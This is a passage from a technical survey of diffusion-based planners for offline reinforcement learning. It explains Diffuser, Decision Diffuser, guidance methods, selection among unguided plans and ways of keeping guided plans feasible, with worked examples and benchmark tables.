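| 0.64 | 0.640 | −0.300 | 0.340 |
| 0.25 | 0.400 | −0.433 | −0.033 |
| 0.0001 | 0.008 | −0.500 | −0.492 |

A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy list and the noise level, and has to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared error:

$$\left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x^k, k) \right\|^2$$

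Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean value. In the third row, a correct noise prediction of −0.5 gives a clean value of $(-0.033 + 0.433)/0.5 = 0.8$. At high noise levels, however, many different trajectories could have produced the same noisy list, and the best prediction under squared error is an average over all of them.

Generation therefore proceeds in many small steps. It starts from pure noise, $x^K$. At each step the network predicts the noise, and the program removes part of it and adds back a smaller random amount. Killingberg and Langseth (2026), in *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning*, give the usual rule, in which $x^{k-1}$ comes from a bell curve with variance $\sigma_k^2$ and mean

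$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{a_k}}\left(x^k - \frac{1-a_k}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x^k,k)\right), \qquad a_k = \frac{\bar\alpha_k}{\bar\alpha_{k-1}}$$

Suppose that half of the logged paths pass a pillar on the left and half on the right. The first prediction is roughly the average path, which runs straight into the pillar. But the first step moves the plan only slightly toward that path, and the random part of the step shifts it slightly to one side. At the next noise level, the network's input is more likely to have come from a path on that side, so its prediction moves further that way. Every prediction is still an average, but the paths on one side count for more and more in it, so the final plan goes left or right.

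### A whole plan instead of one action

Denoising can also produce a single action, as in the policies that Frans and colleagues guided with the label "better". *DPDP* (An and Zhou, 2026) describes such policies as short-sighted because they never lay out the states they will visit. However, a value function can rank the actions available to these policies directly. A planner lays out the states, but its training does not rank different actions that could carry out the same plan.

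The Trajectory Transformer also plans, but it generates each plan in order, one number at a time, so a mistake in an early state affects every later prediction. A diffusion planner revises all the steps together. This also lets an early step depend on a later one. In a maze, for example, the correct first turn depends on where the path has to end.

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, the first of these planners. In each round of denoising, its network combines information only from nearby time steps. Over many rounds, agreement between neighbouring steps spreads until the whole plan is consistent. Because the network mainly learns which short pieces fit together, it can join pieces from different trajectories. For example, after training only on straight paths, Diffuser produced V-shaped paths by switching from one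 line to another where they crossed.

### Diffuser, from array to action

Diffuser represents a plan as an array with one column per time step:

$$\tau = \begin{bmatrix} s_0 & s_1 & \dots & s_T \\ a_0 & a_1 & \dots & a_T \end{bmatrix}$$

On Hopper, each column holds 14 numbers, so the 32-step plans that Janner and colleagues used for locomotion contain 448 numbers in total. The denoising network is a U-Net, a design used in image generation, with filters that slide along the time axis. Because the same filters apply at every step, a user can change the plan's length after training by starting from a longer or shorter array of noise.

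Training the denoising network makes no use of rewards. A second network, $J$, learns to predict the return from noisy versions of logged trajectories, with the loss

$$\left( R(\tau^0) - J(\tau^k) \right)^2$$

where $R(\tau^0)$ is the discounted return of the clean trajectory. The predictor has to cope with noise because the planner consults it at every stage of denoising, when the plan may still be mostly random.

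To choose an action, the program works as follows:

1. Observe the current state and fill the array with noise.
2. Run the denoising network to get the mean $\mu$ of the next, slightly cleaner array.
3. Calculate how the predicted return changes with each number in the array, and shift the mean in the direction that raises it.
4. Draw the cleaner array around the shifted mean, and overwrite its first state with the observed one.
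5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise remains, which takes 20 rounds on the locomotion tasks.
6. Carry out the first action, then make a new plan from the state that follows.

The third step is classifier guidance. The name comes from image generation, where the second network classifies pictures. Written out, the shifted step is

$$\tau^{k-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu + w\,\sigma_k^2\,\nabla J(\mu),\; \sigma_k^2\right)$$

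where $w$ is the guidance weight. The aim is to draw plans with probability proportional to $p(\tau)\,e^{wJ(\tau)}$, so that a plan should be both plausible according to the log and high in return. Kumar and colleagues' formula from 2019 tilts the distribution of returns in the same way.

To see where the shift comes from, take one number $x$ in the array and suppose that the predicted return rises by $g$ for each unit of $x$. Multiplying the bell curve by the tilt adds $wgx$ to its exponent:

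$$-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + wgx = -\frac{\left(x-(\mu+w\sigma^2 g)\right)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

The result is another bell curve of the same width, with its centre shifted by $w\sigma^2 g$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.04$, $g = 5$ and $w = 1$, the centre moves from a torque of 0.3 to 0.5. This is exact only if the predicted return is linear in $x$, which is a reasonable approximation over one small step if the predictor is smooth.

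The fourth step treats planning like inpainting, the task of filling in missing parts of an image. The observed state corresponds to the known pixels, and denoising fills in the rest of the plan to match. Janner and colleagues' procedure writes in the clean value of the known part at each denoising step, while a version described by Killingberg and Langseth first adds noise to it to match the current noise level. The user can also fix the last state to make the same model plan toward a goal.

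Diffuser therefore has no target return. A user cannot ask for a return of 3,600 on Hopper, only for a higher return, and the guidance weight sets how strongly the plan is steered toward one. This means a user cannot request a specific return that is missing from the data, but a large weight may still produce plans unlike those in the data. The weight also needs tuning. Janner and colleagues used 0.1 on every task except Hopper medium-expert, where they used 0.0001. When they shortened the HalfCheetah plans to four steps, they had to lower the weight to 0.001.

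### How well Diffuser worked

Diffuser's strongest results came from mazes and did not involve returns. In Maze2D, a point moving through a maze earns a reward only at the goal, which may be hundreds of steps away. Janner and colleagues fixed the start and the goal, used denoising to fill in the path, and carried out the whole plan without replanning. Diffuser averaged 119.5 over three mazes, better than the reference expert, while IQL averaged 47.0 and CQL 7.7. Knowing the exact dynamics was not enough to do well, since a planner that had them but searched by sampling action sequences averaged only 16.2.

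When the goal moved at the start of every episode, Diffuser averaged 129.4 without retraining, while a version of IQL that took the goal as an input fell to 16.9. On the original mazes, An and Zhou list an average of 159.8 for a rerun of Diffusion-QL, which denoises one action at a time and learns from a value function. Diffuser's lead over IQL and CQL therefore does not show that a whole plan is necessary.

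The second set of experiments used a robot arm and 10,000 demonstrations of block stacking. The same trained model handled three tasks, and only the guidance changed. For building a tower in a given order, one guide steered the planner towards plans that ended in the right arrangement, and another steered it towards contact between the arm and the correct block. On a scale where 100 is a perfect stack, Diffuser scored 58.7 for building any tower, 45.6 for a specified order and 58.9 for a new arrangement. CQL scored 24.4, 0 and 0 on the same tasks.

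Janner and colleagues tested return guidance on the D4RL locomotion datasets, where Diffuser averaged 77.5, about level with CQL and the Trajectory Transformer and slightly ahead of Decision Transformer. They also tried using the trained model only to predict the future, leaving the planning to a conventional search. This did no better than acting at random, which suggests that Diffuser's performance depends on generating and improving the plan in one process.

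Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Hierarchical Planning with Diffusion*, found that Diffuser's plans poorly covered the range of behaviour in the data, so Diffuser could miss high-return trajectories that the data contained. Their Hierarchical Diffuser first plans every $K$-th state, then fills in the steps between. It raised the Maze2D average to 139.9 and the locomotion average to 84.6.

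### Decision Diffuser: states only, with the return as an input

*Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) changed both what the plan contains and how the planner uses the return.

| | Diffuser | Decision Diffuser |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the plan | States and actions | States |
| Source of the action | First action in the plan | Inverse dynamics model |
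| Role of the return | Gradient of a separate predictor | Input to the denoising network |
| What the user sets | Guidance weight | Target return and guidance weight |
| Plan length on locomotion tasks | 32 | 100 |
| Denoising steps on locomotion tasks | 20 | 100 |

Ajay and colleagues left actions out for two reasons. Actions are often discrete, which does not suit Gaussian noise. Continuous actions are often motor torques, which change abruptly from one step to the next and are harder to predict than the smoother motion they cause.

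A robot still needs torques, so a second network works out which action leads from one state to the next:

$$a_t = f_\phi(s_t, s_{t+1})$$

An inverse dynamics model predicts the action that leads from one state to the next, whereas an ordinary dynamics model predicts the next state from an action. Ajay and colleagues used a small two-layer network and trained it on single logged steps with squared error. When the planner runs, the network takes the current state and the next state in the plan and predicts the action between them.

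The inverse dynamics model has habits of its own. An and Zhou apply Bayes' rule to a planned next state $s'$:

$$P(a \mid s, s') = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(s' \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(s' \mid s)}$$

This is the formula for a return-conditioned policy with the next state in place of the return. If two actions are equally likely to reach the planned state and the behaviour policy took one of them nine times as often, the model gives that action nine times the probability, regardless of which is better in the long run. A network trained with squared error outputs a mean of the two actions, which may not reach the planned state. An and Zhou replaced the behaviour policy in this formula with a policy trained on a value function, and fine-tuned a recent planner's inverse dynamics model accordingly. The planner's average score rose from 81.2 to 85.7 on AntMaze but only from 83.4 to 84.3 on locomotion.

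### Classifier-free guidance

Decision Diffuser's denoising network takes the return $y$ as an input. During training, the program replaces the return with a blank value, $\varnothing$, in a random 25% of examples. As in Frans and colleagues' work, one network thereby learns both the conditional and the unconditional prediction, and the program combines them at every denoising step:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x^k, \varnothing, k) + w\left[\epsilon_\theta(x^k, y, k) - \epsilon_\theta(x^k, \varnothing, k)\right]$$

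A weight of 0 ignores the return, and a weight of 1 uses the conditional prediction unchanged. A weight above 1 moves the result past the conditional prediction, further from the unconditional one. If the unconditional prediction for some number is 0.2 and the conditional one is −0.1, a weight of 1.6 gives $0.2 + 1.6 \times (-0.3) = -0.28$. Ajay and colleagues used weights from 1.2 to 1.8, depending on the task. Killingberg and Langseth, among others, write the formula so that a weight of 0.6 has the same effect as 1.6 here.

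The two kinds of guidance are closely related. In terms of the predicted noise, classifier guidance for a label $y$ is

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x^k, k) - w\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\nabla \log p(y \mid x^k)$$

By Bayes' rule, the gradient on the right is the difference between $\nabla \log p(x^k \mid y)$ and $\nabla \log p(x^k)$. A trained denoising network estimates both, because its noise prediction is approximately $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}$ times the gradient of the log-probability. Substituting the two predictions gives the classifier-free formula, so no separate predictor is needed.

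Ajay and colleagues argue that this makes classifier-free guidance safer, because it does not follow a value function's errors. In practice the difference seems small. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained over 6,000 diffusion models and found that the two kinds of guidance performed comparably. Drawing several unguided plans and keeping the best one often beat both.

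Even with guidance, some randomly generated plans will be unusual. Decision Diffuser produces fewer of them by halving the variance of the noise added at each denoising step, which Ajay and colleagues call low-temperature sampling. On Hopper medium-expert, it scored 111.8 with half the variance, 107.1 with the full variance and 104.3 with none.

The full procedure is slow. Each action on Hopper took 1.26 seconds because the program made a new plan with 100 rounds of denoising. Starting from the previous plan with some noise added, instead of from pure noise, cut this to 40 rounds and 0.48 seconds with no loss in performance. Using five rounds cut the time to 0.06 seconds and reduced performance by less than 20%. Janner and colleagues had introduced the same shortcut for Diffuser.

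### Results, and the effect of leaving out actions

The table averages the published locomotion scores over the three robots.

| Method | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 61.4 | 62.0 | 100.8 | 74.7 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 62.3 | 72.0 | 102.3 | 78.9 |
| Diffuser | 65.6 | 67.3 | 99.7 | 77.5 |
| Decision Diffuser | 70.3 | 71.4 | 103.7 | 81.8 |

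Decision Diffuser has the highest average, and its lead is largest on the medium data. Ajay and colleagues also reported a lead over CQL, but they used older published scores for CQL. The later reruns of CQL did about as well as Decision Diffuser. On two kitchen datasets, in which a robot arm has to complete several jobs, Decision Diffuser averaged 61 and CQL averaged 51.2.

To find out which of their changes mattered, Ajay and colleagues tested intermediate versions on Hopper:

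| Version | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 58.5 | 96.8 | 107.6 |
| Plan of states and actions, return as an input | 66.3 | 76.5 | 111.3 |
| Single action, return as an input | 54.1 | 66.5 | 105.6 |
| Decision Diffuser | 79.3 | 100 | 111.8 |

Taking the return as an input raised the score on two datasets but lowered it sharply on the third, so on average the second version is slightly worse than Diffuser. Janner and colleagues had reported 74.3 for Diffuser on the medium data, not 58.5. With their figure, the second version would beat Diffuser on only one dataset. Leaving out the actions improved all three scores. Most of the benefit in this test therefore seems to come from planning over states alone, and little from the switch to classifier-free guidance.

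A block-pushing task supports the explanation about jumpy torques. When the actions were smooth changes in the gripper's position, the version that included actions in the plan succeeded in 87.3% of attempts and Decision Diffuser in 87.8%. When the actions were torques, the rates fell to 71.8% and 84.7%. Lu and colleagues likewise found that using a separate inverse dynamics model made little difference in simple mazes but gave a large advantage in AntMaze and the kitchen.

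The single-action version did worst in the Hopper test, so the plan helps when the return is the model's only guide. With a value function, the order reverses on locomotion. An and Zhou's comparison includes these averages:

| Method | What it generates | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | Plan | 77.5 | 13.3 |
| Decision Diffuser | Plan | 81.8 | 3.0 |
| Lu and colleagues' planner | Plan | 83.5 | 83.2 |
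| Diffusion-QL, rerun | Single action | 89.1 | 80.5 |

Running fast requires good control at every moment but little foresight, which suits a policy that ranks single actions. AntMaze needs foresight, yet both of the 2022 planners almost always fail there. Lu and colleagues' planner succeeds, so planning itself is evidently not the obstacle. Their planner uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, and its planned states are several steps apart, so the same number of columns covers more time. Lu and colleagues found that each change helped on most tasks.

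Randomness removed Decision Diffuser's advantage. Ajay and colleagues replaced a share of the actions in the block-pushing task with random ones, both in the data and in the test:

| Random actions | Decision Diffuser | Diffuser | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.7 | 72.4 | 73.2 | 55.2 |
| 5% | 77.3 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 49.3 |
| 10% | 53.2 | 52.3 | 51.2 | 25.8 |
| 15% | 41.3 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 15.1 |

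Ajay and colleagues attribute the decline to return conditioning, which does not distinguish good actions from lucky ones. That is probably part of the reason, but CQL averages over luck and also got worse, so much of the decline may be due to the task being harder.

### What a request for 1 means

Ajay and colleagues scale the returns in each dataset to between 0 and 1, and always request a return of 1. If 1 corresponds to the best logged return, the request never exceeds the dataset's overall range.

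However, the request stays at 1 throughout the episode. Consider a task with four jobs worth one point each, in which the best logged episodes complete all four:

| Jobs finished | Most still available | On the 0-to-1 scale | Decision Diffuser's request | Request after subtracting rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

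After the first job, a return of 1 is unattainable even if the agent performs perfectly, whereas a Decision Transformer's target becomes unattainable when the agent falls behind. No training example pairs a return of 1 with a state after the first job, so guidance amplifies the network's response to a combination it was never trained on.

Lu and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may explain why classifier-free guidance did no better than classifier guidance. The attainable return changes with the stage of the task, and they see no simple way to adjust the target to match. But a fixed target is not always harmful. In their tests, classifier-free guidance did best in the kitchen, a task with several stages.

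Steady running is also a milder case if returns are discounted. With a discount of 0.99, a robot that receives a reward of 3 per step has a return-to-go of about 298 with 500 steps left and 190 with 100 left. A target return that suits the start of the episode therefore remains reasonable for most of it. A stumble would still make the target too high, as it would for any fixed target.

A planner can also produce a good plan when asked for a return that no logged path achieves from the current state. In a small demonstration, Ajay and colleagues trained Decision Diffuser on 500 paths from A to B and 500 from B to C, with more reward for being closer to C. They then asked it for a high return starting from A. No logged path from A reached C, so the best returns were presumably out-of-distribution from that state. They were still attainable, and Decision Diffuser joined the two kinds of path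 to get from A to C.

A different experiment had the opposite outcome. Ajay and colleagues trained the model on separate gaits of a four-legged robot, using a code for each gait as the input instead of a return. When they used the sum of two codes as the input, the model failed to produce any gait, which they attribute to the absence of such inputs from the training data. Keeping the codes separate and adding the two guidance terms worked. A classifier assigned about 60% of the time steps to one gait and 39% to the other.

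This result seems to conflict with one of Ajay and colleagues' main arguments for the method. They state that Decision Diffuser does not risk distribution shift (drifting away from the states and actions in the log) because it trains by maximum likelihood. Value-based learning can drift because it searches for actions with high estimated values, whereas maximum-likelihood training only makes the logged trajectories more probable given their returns.

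The argument holds for plans generated with a guidance weight of 1 from combinations of state and return similar to those in the log. It does not cover higher weights, or requests for a return of 1 from states where the log has no return close to 1, and later experiments have found guided plans that go outside the data. Ajay and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in the inverse dynamics model, which can give the wrong action if two consecutive states in the plan are unlike any pair in the log.

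## Keeping guided plans feasible

A plan is feasible if the agent can carry it out. A diffusion planner learns which plans are feasible only from logged trajectories, so if guidance pushes a plan far from all of them, the plan may include physically impossible movements. In a planner like Decision Diffuser, both the target return and the guidance weight can push a plan that far.

### How the target and the weight leave the data

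Suppose that a single number $x$ describes a plan. It might be the robot's average speed, rescaled so that across the log it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A small share of the plans earned a high return, and among those $x$ has mean 1 and variance 1. Guidance works with the slope of the log-probability, which is $-x$ for the whole log and $1-x$ for the high-return plans. Classifier-free guidance with weight $w$ combines the two:

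$$-x + w\,[(1-x) - (-x)] = w - x$$

This is the slope for a normal distribution with mean $w$ and variance 1, which is why the centre moved in proportion to the weight in the earlier torque example. A weight of 1 reproduces the high-return plans. A weight of 3 centres the plans on 3, so half of them have $x$ above 3, compared with about 2% of the high-return plans in the log and 0.13% of all logged plans.

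Raising the target can have the same effect. Suppose that the high-return plans have a return of 1 and the rest 0, and that the network extends this pattern in a straight line, so that a request for 3 gives plans centred on 3. With guidance, the centre is then the weight times the target:

| Target | Weight | Centre of the plans | Logged plans at least this far out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 16% |
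| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.13% |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | one in a billion |

A high weight takes plans outside the data even if the network has learned both distributions perfectly, because the formula extends the difference between them. A high target does so only if the network extrapolates, and another network might produce the same plans for a target of 3 as for a target of 1. Neither setting accounts for the point where a larger $x$ stops helping. For example, a robot may earn more by running faster, until it reaches a speed at which it falls. If no logged robot ran that fast, the training data contain nothing that would keep guided plans below that speed.

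An infeasible plan may pass through a wall or jump between two states that no action connects, so the agent does not reach the planned state. The predicted return may also be well above the return the agent achieves. A user can check for both problems by storing each planned next state and predicted return and comparing them with the state reached and the return achieved. Either gap could also come from a poor inverse dynamics model or return predictor, so it is more informative to check whether the gaps widen as the guidance weight or target return rises.

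### How the error grows with the request

In *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023) analysed how far a diffusion model's output falls short of the requested reward. Their theory applies to any generated data, including plans. Each example is a list of $D$ numbers, but the real examples all lie on a flat surface with only $d$ dimensions, much as feasible plans all obey the same physics. The reward changes steadily along the surface and includes a penalty for leaving it. A predictor trained on a small set of labelled examples estimates the rewards of $n$ unlabelled ones, and the diffusion model trains on those $n$ examples paired with their estimated rewards.

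They proved that the shortfall is at most the sum of three errors. One comes from the reward predictor, one from generating the wrong examples along the surface, and one from leaving the surface. If the spread of the data on the surface is known, the error along the surface for a requested reward $a$ is at most a constant times

$$a \cdot \max(a, d) \cdot \left(\frac{d^2 D + D^2 d}{n}\right)^{1/6}$$

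For requests below $d$, this limit grows in proportion to the request. Above $d$, it grows with the square of the request, because the data cover such rewards very poorly. The limit shrinks only with the number of examples to the power of 1/6, so if the request doubles, keeping the limit the same takes $2^6 = 64$ times as many examples below $d$ and $4^6 = 4{,}096$ times as many above it. The limit on the average distance from the surface also grows with the request. The theory leaves the constants unspecified, so users cannot use it to predict the target at which a particular planner will fail.

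Yuan and colleagues' simulation, which used a 16-dimensional surface inside a 64-dimensional space, showed the same pattern as the collapsing target sweeps described earlier. As the requested reward increased, the average reward first rose almost in proportion, then fell while the examples moved further from the surface.

They also tested an image generator, Stable Diffusion, with a reward that favoured colourful scenes. They steered it with a reward predictor $\mu(x)$ and a specific target $y$, which gives the guidance

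$$\frac{y - \mu(x)}{\sigma^2}\,\nabla \mu(x)$$

where $1/\sigma^2$ sets the strength. The target therefore acts as part of the weight. If the predicted reward is 1, changing the request from 2 to 16 makes the push 15 times as strong. Higher targets raised the predicted reward, but they also widened the gap between the predicted and true rewards. The pictures became more colourful and their quality got worse.

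A later analysis, *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024), studies guidance without a separate reward predictor. It still finds that the shortfall depends on how far the requested distribution is from the data, so removing the predictor eliminates one source of error but doesn't solve the problem of sparse data.

### Drawing unguided plans and choosing the best

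A planner can also seek high returns without guidance by drawing many plans from the model, scoring each with a critic, and acting on the best one. The critic is a network trained on clean logged trajectories to predict their returns. Lu and colleagues drew 50 plans for each decision and compared this method with both kinds of guidance.

To test guidance fairly, they tuned the weight for classifier guidance between 0.001 and 10 on each task. For classifier-free guidance, they tuned the weight between 1 and 6. They also tuned the target between 0.5 and 1.5, because always requesting 1, as Decision Diffuser does, could produce unrealistic or unstable plans. The table gives average scores. On the first three groups of tasks, each method uses the spacing between planned states that worked best for it.

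| Tasks | One unguided plan | Classifier guidance | Classifier-free guidance | Best of many unguided plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | 58.8 | 127.3 | 93.5 | 163.6 |
| AntMaze | 68.3 | 71.3 | 57.1 | 83.2 |
| Franka Kitchen | 64.5 | 62.3 | 88.6 | 83.8 |
| Adroit hand | 60.9 | 62.0 | 67.7 | 69.5 |

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, selecting among several unguided plans did best on every benchmark except the kitchen tasks. On AntMaze, classifier-free guidance did worse than a single unguided plan. Tuning the guidance weight could not fix this because the lowest value they tried was 1, which still conditions fully on the target.

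Lu and colleagues suggest that selection works well when the log contains many near-optimal trajectories, as it does for the two kinds of maze. Most of the kitchen data is suboptimal. A calculation supports this explanation. If 5% of the model's plans are good, 50 draws include at least one good plan 92% of the time. That falls to 39% if 1% are good, and to 5% if 0.1% are good. Guidance can make such rare plans common, but selection can only choose one if the model happens to draw it.

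The Adroit results also fit the explanation, but only weakly. On the four expert datasets, selection averaged 115.4 and classifier-free guidance averaged 111.7. On the four datasets that mix human demonstrations with a cloned policy's attempts, selection and guidance averaged about the same, at 23.6 and 23.8.

Their other explanation is that the target stays fixed as the task progresses. Selection avoids this problem because the critic only ranks plans that start from the present state. In the kitchen tasks, the benefit of reaching rare plans seems to have outweighed this advantage.

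Selection also requires less tuning. Lu and colleagues tried 35 combinations of target and weight for Decision Diffuser on each Adroit task, and it averaged 71.2, only slightly above their own planner's 69.5.

### Why selection stays closer to the data

Every candidate comes from the unguided model, so each is about as plausible as that model's ordinary plans. Choosing the best of $N$ candidates can raise the probability of any kind of plan by a factor of at most $N$, whereas guidance can raise it without such a limit. The limit exists because a plan can be chosen only if it appears among the $N$ draws. With 50 candidates, a plan that the model would produce once in a million draws can be chosen at most once in 20,000 decisions.

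In the one-number example, the largest of 50 draws averages about 2.2 and exceeds 4 in fewer than one decision in 500. Guidance with a weight of 10 would centre the distribution at 10.

Selection can still favor plans that the critic overrates. The chosen plan's predicted return tends to be too high, just as the best of several noisy test scores does. This is harmless if all the plans are equally good, but harmful if the critic badly overrates some rare kind of plan. Drawing more candidates makes such a plan more likely to appear, and selection will then choose it.

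Guidance has a similar weakness, but it follows the critic's gradient to plans that may be unlike anything in the critic's training data. With selection, the critic scores only plans close to that data, where its estimates should be better. Selection takes more computation because the planner has to generate 50 plans for every decision.

### Making each transition possible

Several methods keep guidance and add a constraint. One approach is to check that each planned state could follow from the one before it. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning*, train one model to predict the next state and another to predict the reward. While the diffusion model trains, they add a penalty for impossible transitions:

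$$\sum_t \left\| s_{t+1} - \hat T(s_t, a_t) \right\|^2$$

where $\hat T(s_t, a_t)$ is the predicted next state. They also give high-return trajectories more weight and favour plans with a high predicted reward. During planning, guidance follows the slope of the predicted reward plus the log-probability of each transition.

The transition term limits how far guidance can move a plan from the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts a next position of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the predicted reward rises by 5 for each unit of position. Reward guidance alone would keep increasing the position. With both terms equally weighted, a planned position $x$ scores $5x - (x-1)^2/0.02$, which is highest at $x = 1.05$. Small errors like this can still add up over a long plan.

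Zhang and Guo's method averaged 87.9 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 77.5 for Diffuser and 84.6 for Hierarchical Diffuser. On Hopper and Walker2d, removing the transition penalty lowered the average from 100.3 to 97.2, and removing transition guidance lowered it to 97.7. Removing either of the reward-based changes to training had a smaller effect.

However, all of these reduced versions still beat Diffuser's 88.1 on the same six datasets by at least 9 points. Zhang and Guo used plans of 100 steps and 100 rounds of denoising, while the published Diffuser used 32 steps and 20 rounds, so part of the gain may come from these settings rather than dynamics. Their method also lost to Hierarchical Diffuser in the largest mazes, where breaking a long route into shorter ones helps.

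In *Dynamics‑Aligned Diffusion Planning for Offline RL*, Wang, Jiang and Tan (2026) also add dynamics to the guidance. One version keeps the planned states reachable with a model that predicts the next state, and the other keeps the actions executable with an inverse dynamics model. They report that both versions beat earlier offline methods on Maze2D and locomotion and reduced the mismatch between planned and possible transitions.

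A learned dynamics model can detect only some infeasible plans because it is trained on the same log as the planner. It is least accurate for unfamiliar states and actions, which are the ones strong guidance produces, so a plan could match the model's predictions exactly and still be impossible.

### Bringing plans back towards the data

Other methods check whether the whole plan resembles the logged trajectories. They assume, as in Yuan and colleagues' theory, that feasible plans lie on a thin surface, often called the data manifold, within the space of all possible arrays of numbers.

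*Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (Jeon, Min and Park, 2025) proved that guidance can pull a plan off the surface of feasible plans. In the paper's example, the score that guides the plan has a narrow peak on the surface and a broad one off it. Guidance that starts from pure noise mostly follows the slope of the broad peak, so the plan settles there and is infeasible. If guidance instead starts from a finished unguided plan with a little noise added, it begins on the surface and reaches the narrow peak.

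*Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee and Choi, 2025) corrects the plan during denoising. After a guided step, the method finds logged trajectories close to the plan, adds noise to them to match the current noise level, and fits a flat surface through them. It then projects the plan onto the nearest point on that surface. The projection removes movement away from the surface but not along it. In the one-number example, the surface is the whole line, so projection would not move a plan at 3 or even 10.

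*Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis by Automatic Detection of Infeasible Plans* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2023) introduces a method that would detect such a plan. The method adds noise to a finished plan, denoises it and measures how far the plan has moved. A plan that resembles the data should end up close to where it started, while an implausible one should move further, towards the data. In the one-number example, if the noise makes up half of the variance, a plan at 0.5 moves to 0.25 on average and a plan at 3 moves to 1.5, a shift six times as large. The method trains a network to predict this shift and uses the predictions to guide new plans towards small shifts. It cannot distinguish impossible plans from excellent but rare ones, since both would move a long way.

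Jeon and colleagues used their result to build a two-stage planner. It first generates a varied set of plans, using a force that pushes them apart. It then picks a random point on each plan, adds noise to the rest and denoises it again with guidance. Finally, it keeps the plan with the highest score. They tested the planner on objectives that were absent from training, such as collecting a piece of gold on the way through a maze, or placing blocks where a narrow peak in the score was better than a broad one.

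| Method | Gold in a maze | Placing blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 6.8 | 31.1 |
| Best of several plans | 21.1 | 35.7 |
| First stage only | 24.7 | 35.5 |
| Both stages, no force pushing plans apart | 40.1 | 66.6 |
| Full method | 43.7 | 66.8 |

The second stage, which follows the proof in starting guidance from an existing plan, produced almost all of the improvement. The force that keeps plans apart added little. These tasks supply the objective directly, so the tests do not cover errors in a learned return predictor.

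### Guiding only part of the plan

Guidance usually applies the same weight to a whole plan, although some parts may need it more than others. Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion, from 2025, searches for the parts that benefit. It builds on a diffusion model that can denoise early parts of a plan before later ones, and works as follows:

1. It divides the plan into pieces and builds a tree in which each branch adds a piece.
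2. For each new piece, it chooses whether to use guidance.
3. It completes the rest of the plan roughly, with only a few denoising steps, and scores the result.
4. It uses the score to update its estimate for every piece on that branch. It then returns to the most promising branches, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried.

With five pieces there are already 32 ways to choose which ones to guide, and each can lead to many different plans, so the search is slow. *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion* (Yoon, Cho and colleagues, 2025) speeds it up by exploring many branches at once and planning only every few states. The table gives results for the largest mazes tested, where the goal is up to 1,000 steps away. Diffusion Forcing is the underlying model without the search.

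| Method | Point maze: success | Point maze: planning time | Ant maze: success | Ant maze: planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 0% | 6.4 s | 0% | 6.5 s |
| Diffusion Forcing | 50% | 45.6 s | 24% | 67.0 s |
| Tree search | 100% | 264.2 s | 94% | 214.5 s |
| Fast tree search | 100% | 2.4 s | 90% | 2.5 s |

The search made a large difference in both mazes, and the fast version needed less time than Diffuser. But planning only every few states can reduce accuracy. In the second-largest point maze, the fast version succeeded in 80% of attempts and the original in 98%. Yoon and colleagues attribute this gap to too few training examples from some starting positions. When a robot arm had to move three cubes, the success rate rose from 8% for Diffuser to 40% with the original search and 50% with the fast one.

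A tree search can reject an infeasible plan only if the score penalises it. In these tasks, the planner is given the goal. If the scores came from a learned return predictor instead, a longer search would be more likely to find a plan that the predictor overrates, just as selecting from more candidates would.

### Setting a limit on guidance

Sun and Cheng (2026), in *LRT-Diffusion*, replace the fixed guidance weight with a statistical test. Their method is for diffusion policies, which generate one action instead of a plan. One part of the network learns from all logged actions, and another learns only from the 20% with the highest advantages. At each denoising step they give two predictions, $\mu_{\text{all}}$ and $\mu_{\text{good}}$, and the program aims between them:

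$$\mu = \mu_{\text{all}} + \beta\,(\mu_{\text{good}} - \mu_{\text{all}}), \qquad \beta = \frac{\beta_{\max}}{1 + e^{-(\ell - \tau)/\delta}}$$

The evidence $\ell$ measures how much better the "good" prediction has matched the denoising so far. If the "good" prediction for a torque is 0.2 and the other is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, then drawing 0.15 adds 1 to the evidence and drawing 0.05 subtracts 1. Once the evidence passes the threshold $\tau$, the weight $\beta$ rises towards its maximum, and $\delta$ sets how sharply it rises. The maximum is never above 1, so this rule cannot push past the "good" prediction. In the one-number example, the centre would stay between 0 and 1.

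Sun and Cheng simulate thousands of actions and set the threshold $\tau$ so that the evidence passes it in only a chosen fraction of cases, such as 5%. With 5,000 simulations, they can guarantee with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 2 percentage points above that fraction. This guarantee is useful for a limit of 10%, but for a nominal limit of 0.1% it only ensures a rate below about 2%.

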